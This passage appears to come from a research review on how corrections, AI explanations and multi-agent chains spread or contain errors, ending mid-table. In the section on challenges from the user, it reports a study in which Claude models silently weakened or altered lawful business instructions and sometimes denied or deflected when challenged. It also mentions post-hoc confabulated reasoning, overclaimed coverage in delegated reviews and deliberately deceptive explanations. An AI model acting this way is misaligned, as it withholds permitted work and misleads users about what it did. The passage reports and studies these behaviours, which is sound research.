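Later studies found that a retraction alone typically halves the number of references to a false claim, a larger reduction than Johnson and Seifert observed. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that it halves them at most. An emphatic retraction can backfire. In one study, readers relied on the false claim more after a report said that paint and gas "were never on the premises". Repeating a retraction helped when people had encountered the claim several times, but if they had read it only once, three retractions worked no better than one.

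Warnings help if they are specific and come first. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who learned in detail about the continued influence effect before reading a story relied less on its retracted claims, but they still relied on them to some extent.

A correction works best when it replaces the false explanation with another. The replacement has to be plausible and account for the same facts, and ideally it also shows why the mistake seemed right. People may reject one that is much more complicated than the original. In the refrigerator case, telling the analyst only that the 17% is wrong would leave them with no other rate to use and no reason for the error. It would be better to explain that restaurant refrigerators last sixteen years, which gives a rate of about 6%, and, if the six-year figure came from ice machines,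 to explain that too.

The 2012 review warned that repeating a false claim to correct it might strengthen belief by making the claim more familiar. Its main example was a leaflet of myths and facts about flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading it, people mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen it. Swire and colleagues later pointed out that this study was unpublished and that they could not find the results for that comparison. They knew of no clear demonstration of the effect in peer-reviewed research. Ecker and colleagues now recommend stating the false claim once, with a warning before it and an explanation of why it is wrong. In a business memo, stating the old figure also lets colleagues search for it in their own files.

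### Competing accounts of the continued influence effect

Researchers agree that a correction does not erase the original claim from memory, but they disagree about what goes wrong next. The integration account holds that people fail to connect the correction firmly enough with what they already believe. Johnson and Seifert's results fit this view, because a retraction that offers no other cause leaves the event unexplained, and people keep using the old cause to explain it. Ecker and colleagues report that corrections work better when they help readers notice the conflict between the original claim and the correction.

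According to the selective retrieval account, the failure happens later, when people use what they have learned. The false claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, while remembering that it was false takes effort. If so, corrections should fade with time and work less well for people with weaker recall. Swire and colleagues tested both predictions by correcting common myths and asking people to rate their belief again up to three weeks later. People over 65 were worse at retaining the corrections, and detailed corrections lasted longer than brief ones. Belief in confirmed facts also held up better than disbelief in corrected myths over one week, but not over three.

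Forgetting a correction cannot fully explain why a false claim continues to influence people. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed people social media posts that accused fictional politicians of misconduct, followed by posts that refuted the accusations. People still rated the accused politicians lower than others, both immediately and two days later, even when the researchers counted only cases in which people correctly remembered which posts they had seen. People probably had the refutation in mind when they gave the immediate ratings, seconds after reading it, though they may not have thought of it while giving the later ratings, even if they recognised it in a memory test.

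Some continued influence may come from reasonable doubt about the correction. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect was notably larger among people who said they did not believe the retraction. If the analyst suspects that the supplier exaggerates how long its refrigerators last, an estimate based on twelve years may come from that suspicion and not from the chatbot. Experiments should therefore ask participants whether they believed the correction as well as whether they remember it.

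The two memory accounts also imply different remedies. If the problem is integration, a corrected memo should put the old and new figures side by side and explain the difference. If the problem is retrieval, a reminder when the analyst starts the next forecast should help more.

### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything?

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) proposes a Tri-System Theory that adds System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI outside the brain. People can use System 3 to support their own thinking or to replace it.

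Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep evaluating the result. An analyst who asks a chatbot for a refrigerator's lifetime is offloading if they consider whether the answer, six years, is plausible, and surrendering if they paste it into a memo without checking it. Shaw and Nave stress that surrender can be sensible when the AI is the better judge.

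They also distinguish surrender, a broader tendency to stop deliberating, from automation bias, which they treat as a set of specific errors. The new term fills a gap in the vocabulary because the analyst's case fits neither automation bias, in which a person overrides contrary evidence, nor offloading, in which a person still evaluates the answer. The analyst had no contrary evidence and did not evaluate the answer.

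Surrender is less clearly a separate mechanism. Shaw and Nave infer it mainly from experiments in which people's accuracy rose when a chatbot was right and fell when it was wrong. Automation bias would produce the same pattern, and so would a deliberate decision to save time by not checking. In a critique written with help from the AI model Claude, Shimabukuro objects that Shaw and Nave assert, but do not demonstrate, that surrender differs from automation bias. Raising the stakes would not distinguish surrender from avoiding the effort of checking either, because people would be expected to scrutinise answers more in both cases.

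Shaw and Nave suggest that people who surrender to an AI may not know that they have deferred, and may come to think of its reasoning as their own. Someone who skips a check to save time should know that they skipped it. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by asking participants afterwards which answers they had verified and which reasons they had thought of themselves, then comparing the replies with a recording of the session. The distinction would matter when the work is passed on, because an analyst who knows that a figure is unchecked can say so in the memo.

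## Tests on models alone: how errors are repeated, defended and passed on

A model may build the rest of its reply on an error before anyone reads it. The error can also pass to another model, for example if the analyst's colleague asks a second chatbot to turn the memo into slides. Researchers test both cases by planting false claims in a model's input or asking it questions with known answers. These tests involve only models, so they can't show which errors a person would have caught.

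### How one false statement leads to the next

A language model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a reply opens with a wrong "No", the most likely continuation is a reason for "No". Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number was prime. Both models nearly always answered first and explained afterwards. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave as its reason that 9677 equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

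When the researchers opened a new session and asked about each false claim separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT 67%, so the models had made many claims they could reject. The researchers had chosen questions that took several steps to work out in order to provoke such errors. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors on one set of questions and left error rates of at most 10% and 30% on the other two. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

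Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes in a long task still affect models that reason before they answer, as most leading models now do. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers and had to keep a running total of the numbers as the researchers named one word after another. They edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They then scored the 100th addition on its own, so a wrong total inherited from earlier steps did not count against the model.

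Without reasoning, models made more new mistakes when the record of earlier answers contained more errors, and this happened in larger models too. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a record full of errors as after one with none. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

A model can't work out a fact it never learned by recalculating, as it can with a sum. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, tried to recall when a researcher had received an honour. It began with "maybe in 2005", then invented details to support that date and grew more confident. The refrigerator lifetime is a fact of this kind, so more reasoning might only have made the chatbot's explanation longer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*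 (2026), a survey of this research, points out that longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make errors and to correct them, and that tests should count both.

### Whether models correct themselves

A model that leaves an error standing may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The difference in how often the model then reached the right answer gives its "blind spot":

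blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could have corrected most of these errors but had not started to.

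Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example replies, the median reply contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the median reply contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

The results were much worse for errors that models had made without help. When Tsui presented these as the user's errors, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues' 87% is probably so much higher because they isolated one claim that needed only a single simple check, such as whether 13 divides 9677. Models also tend to make errors where they lack knowledge, and asking them to look again doesn't supply it. If the analyst had asked the chatbot to recheck its answer, it might have fixed a division error but probably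 not the six-year lifetime.

### False premises and challenges from the user

Users introduce errors too. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tested models in conversations about an image. In the third turn, researchers asked about something that wasn't in the image, such as why a nonexistent object was running. The fourth question referred to the object only as "it", and the fifth asked the model to reason about causes or make a comparison. Models tended to follow the conversation rather than the image, and drew conclusions that would have been logical if the object had existed.

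Tsui's models had often corrected users' errors, but those errors were given as answers to the question, so the models could judge them. In the image test, the false claim was a premise of the question. The analyst could easily ask a question with a false premise too, such as "With a six-year lifetime, how many refrigerators will the next region replace?"

A challenge from the user can also expose a problem, but only if the user first notices something to challenge. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with an average of 6% for the other 13 models. AlShikh then challenged Claude over 65 of these changes. In 75% of cases it acknowledged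 substituting its own judgement, and in 20% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. These were unrequested edits, not factual errors, so the same rates may not apply to a false figure.

### Reasoning text that follows the answer

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a direct test of whether models' written reasoning is faithful. The researchers could predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, using its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To test whether the activations influenced the answer, the researchers altered them to favour a different one, and the models often switched to it.

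When the researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer, the written reasoning went wrong in several ways. Some of it used false premises to support the answer, which the paper calls confabulation. Some started from true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and a considerable share had both false premises and invalid logic. Confabulation is the hardest of these for a reader to notice, because the answer does follow from the premises. The chatbot's claim that a six-year lifetime means replacing one refrigerator in six has the same form.

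A model's written reasoning sometimes helps produce its answer, rather than being added after the answer is settled. In Sinha and colleagues' task, even large models could add no more than about six numbers in one turn when they had to answer immediately, while GPT-5 added more than 2,100 with reasoning, so the written steps must have contributed to those sums.

### Whether a second model gives an independent check

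The value of asking another model to review an answer depends on whether the two models miss different errors. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) put 346 false figures into summaries of company accounts and asked four models to find them without access to the accounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses had been unrelated, both models would have missed about 23 of the same figures (95 × 84 ÷ 346), but the actual number was 45.

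DeepSeek caught 50 of the 95 errors that Gemini had missed, compared with the 72 expected if the two models' misses were independent. In all six pairings of the four models, the number of shared misses was between 1.6 and 2.4 times what would be expected under independence. A second model still helps, but multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many errors both models will miss.

Similar training may explain some of the overlap, but some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch without the source. The models caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages, many of which were obviously implausible, but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. Two accountants without the company's accounts might also miss the same errors.

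Checking answers with a different method may help more than getting a second opinion. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini correctly answered 20 of 133 questions about office documents. Letting it recalculate its answers in code raised the score to 28. A further review, by either GPT-5.4 mini itself or a separate model called Jev, raised it to 29.

Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, take a stricter position for software that has to meet nuclear quality standards. They warn that similar models may write both a program and its tests, and make the same mistake in both. Their guidance requires human review regardless of any AI review, and requires testing the software against problems with known solutions. They did not measure whether human reviewers caught more errors than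 AI ones.

### A false cost in a chain of four models

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar tracked their 346 false figures through a chain of four agents, each a copy of GPT-4o mini with its own instructions. The "researcher" extracted figures from company filings, the "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, the "writer" turned them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the "reviewer" checked whether the report was consistent. Each agent received only the text from the one before, so only the researcher could consult the filings.

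A program planted the errors in the researcher's output for 140 questions. It raised or lowered dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer sees only the report and approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

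An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The cost actually fell by 4%, so the report explains an increase that never happened. Deleting the $71.2 billion figure would still leave the growth rate and its supposed cause in the report. The explanation may also make the error harder to correct in a reader's mind, as the paint and gas cylinders did in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse fire experiment.

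Two detectors checked every stage for the false figures. One was GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the correct values, and the other was a program that compared numbers with those values.

| Text examined | Model judge | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
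| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handoff, where figures turned into calculations, and hardly changed at the last. By the end, both detectors missed the same 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%.

That may overstate the share of errors that reached the reader undetected, because some false figures may have dropped out of the text. When Singh and Pawar ran a similar chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures still appeared in the final report. This survival rate may understate how many errors remained, because it appears to count only the false figure itself. A report that omitted the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would then count as free of the error.

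### Multiplying the escape rates

Singh and Pawar next added a check at each of the three handoffs. It compared the text with reference values, flagged any mismatch and passed a correction to the next agent. The first check flagged 75.4% of the false figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Subtracting each from 100% gives the share that escaped, and multiplying those shares gives a predicted survival rate:

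0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The predicted survival rate was 10.6%, but 16.2% of the false figures survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and format changes that caused the checks to miss some errors.

A more basic problem with the calculation is that the second and third rates cover all 346 errors, not just those that got past the earlier checks. The first check flagged 261, and the other two flagged only 5 of the remaining 85. The correct product is therefore 0.246 × (80 ÷ 85), or 23.1%, which is the share of errors that escaped all three checks. Since only 16.2% survived, some errors must have disappeared without being flagged.

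The third escape rate, 89.3%, also makes late errors look harder to catch than they were, because only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text by then. If all the flags were for figures still in the text, the third check caught about 43% of the false figures it could have caught, compared with 74% for the second and 78% for the first.

### Whether early checks beat late ones

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, based on a comparison of three chains:

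| | No checks | One check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the end could flag an error but not correct it, because no agent came after it, so it couldn't improve survival. The small difference between the first two columns is most likely chance variation between runs. A fair test would have sent the flagged report back for correction. In the earlier experiment, the number-matching program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, compared with 91.9% at the start. Early checks probably have an advantage, but the comparison doesn't show how large it is.

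Chance may also account for part of the drop in quality scores to 3.93, because the scores differ by 0.28 between two chains that should have produced equally good reports. Singh and Pawar give another reason. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report. The score measured only consistency, so better accuracy did not raise it.

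They advise organisations with limited resources to add the first check before the others, but they did not test a chain with that check alone. The first check flagged 75% of the false figures, yet 70% of them still appeared in the analyst's text. The share had fallen to 25% by the writer's stage, so the second check may account for much of the reduction.

The checks also had the unusual advantage that the correct values were available in advance. A company that already had those values would not need to ask a model. In ordinary work, the nearest equivalent is to look up each figure in its source, which takes longer and may fail.

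Today's models are far stronger than the ones in this chain and might make fewer errors or notice more of them. But a later agent can't recover the $63.1 billion figure by reasoning from a report that mentions only $71.2 billion; it needs access to the filing.

### Chains that share more information

Errors can lessen as they pass between models. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier replies. In three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell by more than a third, from 0.422 for the first reply to 0.272 for the last.

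Factual accuracy fell over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score could improve even so, because it combines a model's judgement with how closely each claim resembles a set of reference facts, rather than simply counting false claims. A vaguer reply might therefore score better without being more accurate. It is safer to conclude that extra agents did not amplify errors here than that they made the answers more reliable.

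An agent can cause errors by leaving out information that another agent needs. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares a single agent that searches the web with a pair in which one agent assigns the search to another and sees only the other's final response. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the pairs. A single agent can see that the page failed to load and try another source, but in a pair, the agent writing the answer may never learn of the problem. The affected questions may have differed between the groups, so the gap may overstate or understate the harm from delegation.

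Delegation can also help. In an experiment for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), six models reviewed collections of files, with instructions either to use other agents or to work alone. Across 1,200 runs, the models covered more of the material when they delegated. But when a review was incomplete, the final report could still mislead readers about how much the agents had covered.

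### Repeated edits to one document

Models also pass errors on when they edit a file several times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts to sheet music. To score the edits without writing reference answers, the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. A model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

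Each model did ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and started every edit in a new session. The scores show how much of the original content remained intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The damage accumulated but didn't accelerate. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same proportion on every round trip as on the first, only 56% of the content would have been intact at the end, instead of 71.5%.

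About 80% of the loss came from rare, large failures, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of runs, so a user who inspected one or two edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

The type of document made a large difference. Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 did worse with longer documents and with irrelevant files present. Giving four models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of six points.

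Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Few users would leave 20 edits unread. The score also counts missing content, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the remaining statements are false.

The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and no one appears to have published a retest on later models. GPT-5.4 scored almost five times as high as GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, so the best models of late 2026 probably lose less than 25%.

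A newer model can still make unwanted changes, and the system around it affects how many. *EditPPT* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna on 183 slide-editing tasks, using a system that divides the work among five specialised agents. When a single agent replaced the five, the model changed 98 slides it should have left alone, compared with 9 for the full system. Most of these mistakes came from requests to change every slide that met some condition. Checking the slides after each edit, and retrying if necessary, raised the success rate by only 3.3 percentage points.

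## Experiments on explanations attached to wrong answers

To find out whether explanations do more harm than good, researchers have to compare answers with and without them, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Not every experiment included all four combinations, and several had at most 25 people per group.

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that research from that period studied older AI systems, whose explanations were typically importance scores or highlighted parts of the input rather than fluent prose.

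In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers to check claims, some with a language model's explanations and others with a search engine. People with the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. The study compared the explanations with a search engine rather than with the model's verdict alone, so it doesn't show how much of the overreliance came from the explanation. Each group also had only 16 people.

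### Factual questions, with and without an explanation

Kim and colleagues compared bare and explained answers directly. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. The reply contained a bare answer, an answer with an explanation, an answer with links to sources, or an answer with both. The table gives the share of people who ended up with Theta's answer:

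| Theta's answer | Alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and the wrong answer to these was usually the more plausible one.

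Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The 4.6-point increase alone could be due to chance, but across replies with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by an average of 6.7 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 11).

Participants rated explanations for wrong answers almost the same as explanations for right ones. Asked how well a reply justified its answer, they gave an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to Theta's wrong answers also reduced the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, from 65% to 28%.

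A company whose chatbot is usually right might still want the explanations. If Theta had been right on 90 questions out of 100, then at the rates in the table, explanations would have raised the number of right answers people accepted from about 60 to about 70, and the number of wrong answers they accepted from about 7.8 to about 8.3. This assumes people would treat a reliable chatbot as they treated Theta, which was wrong half the time, though they weren't told that.

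### Explanations written to mislead

Kim and colleagues got their wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied such explanations as a form of misinformation in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes deceptively, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations.

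Wrong labels increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more when they came with explanations. Neither a habit of careful reflection nor people's level of trust in AI reliably protected them.

Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones. Part of that difference may come from people's initial beliefs, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can move much further away from the truth than towards it. Danry and colleagues made their explanations false on purpose. A chatbot that hallucinates hasn't been told to give false explanations, although what it writes can look the same to the reader.

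### Reasoning that readers can't check

Palod and colleagues wanted to know what people do when they can follow an explanation but can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

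One group saw only the answers. Another saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what the leading companies show their users. The last two groups saw text that a different model wrote afterwards, arguing either for the answer or both for and against it. The d′ column, calculated here from the two acceptance rates, measures how well each group told right answers from wrong ones:

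| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, seeing the full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 41.9% and 43.9% among those who saw the reasoning, its summary or a one-sided argument. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust and persuade people without informing them, which is stronger than their figures support.

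The experiment is too small to show whether these explanations increased the acceptance of errors or left it unchanged. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce differences of up to 14 points, and the figures for wrong answers all differ by less than that.

The participants' ratings also bear on faithfulness. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument, even though it came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer, and 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of the answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

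A larger experiment found no benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a short table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three of the four groups also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 20 cases.

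Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than predictions alone, but extremely persuasive explanations had no clear effect, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy, but neither prediction held.

The researchers then looked at the AI's right and wrong predictions separately. Much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make participants more accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

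GPT-4o's explanations in this task added no evidence about whether the student passed. They made a story out of the student's study time and past failures, which the reader could already see in the table. Those facts make a pass more or less likely but don't determine it.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing people the answer first and the explanation second. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either an explanation in words or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

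Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right picture 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. The explanation seems to have made people surer of answers they had already chosen, though the group was small.

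### Flaws that readers can see

Three of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contradicted themselves. One reply said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with these self-contradictory replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong replies whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions after generating the replies rather than inserting them at random, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

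Seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, which were short and required no special knowledge. Contradictions in a long technical report would presumably stop fewer people from accepting its claims.

Similarly, Danry and colleagues found that participants considered logically invalid explanations less credible. The researchers call an explanation valid if its reasons would, if true, support the conclusion, even when those reasons are false. If the chatbot had told the refrigerator analyst that restaurants replace 17% of their refrigerators a year because kitchens are hot, the analyst might have noticed that the reason doesn't support the number. But the explanation it gave was valid, so an analyst trained to spot bad logic would have found nothing wrong.

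The clearest benefit from explanations comes from another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, in which 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. These questions give a short passage and ask what follows from it. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. "Error recovery" in the table means that the student rejected a wrong answer and picked the right one:

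| What students saw | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Students who saw them were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

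The same kind of explanation did not have this effect for visual puzzles. In a study with 100 students, those who saw explanations in words recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate among the groups with AI help, although the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. An LSAT passage contains everything needed to answer the question, so a student can check each step of the explanation against the text and see where it goes wrong. With a description of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes before checking them. Palod and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the skill to check a solution, even though they had the whole problem in front of them. Marusich and colleagues' participants were skilled enough but didn't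 have the evidence they needed. The explanations for Kim and colleagues' questions stated facts that nobody could confirm without looking them up.

Cohen and colleagues' studies differed in more than checkability, however. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and weaker model than ChatGPT-5, so they may simply have been worse. The LSAT study had 20 students in each group, so its result needs to be repeated with a larger sample. A radiology experiment, covered with the other trials on professionals, also found that step-by-step explanations helped.

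### Right answers lost after reading a model's analysis

People can also make wrong decisions when the model is right. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where the wording of a model's output leads people to a worse decision than they would make if they used the same information rationally. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, read an analysis by one of eight models, and answered again.

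People's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 responses after they read a model's analysis, and the better models helped more. With GPT-5.1's analysis, people corrected a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 2.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's, they corrected a wrong answer in 20% of cases and never abandoned a right one. With analysis from the worst of the eight models, a small open model, they corrected a wrong answer in 15.1% of cases and abandoned a right one in 6.6%.

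On average, people gave up a right answer in 2.8% of all responses, including responses from people who did not begin with the right answer. Among people who did, 10.3% gave it up when the model was wrong, and 5.6% gave it up when the model had reached the same answer. In one example, a participant had rightly reasoned that a patient with earwax could hear well and had no other problems, but changed the answer after reading in the analysis that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

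Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes to cognitive biases, based on the reasons people gave afterwards. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from other causes, because no group saw the model's answer without its analysis and no group answered twice without help. If people change their minds unprompted as often as in Yao's experiment (3.1% of the time), perhaps half of the 5.6% is unrelated to the model.

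Deference to the AI as an expert was the most common "bias", appearing in 58.9% of the reasons that Cheng and colleagues classified. Much of that deference was sensible, since GPT-5.1 answered 86.7% of its questions correctly and the participants scored 45.7% alone. Participants lost far more by ignoring good advice than by deferring to the AI. When the model was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right answer only 36.4% of the time.

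### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy that makes people accept fewer wrong answers may only have made them warier of everything. Palod and colleagues and Kim and colleagues report what happened to right answers as well, and so do Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, who tested explanations of why an AI was unsure. The table compares each remedy with an ordinary explanation:

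| Remedy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against, instead of only for (Palod and colleagues) | 74.0% → 67.7% | 58.0% → 46.9% |
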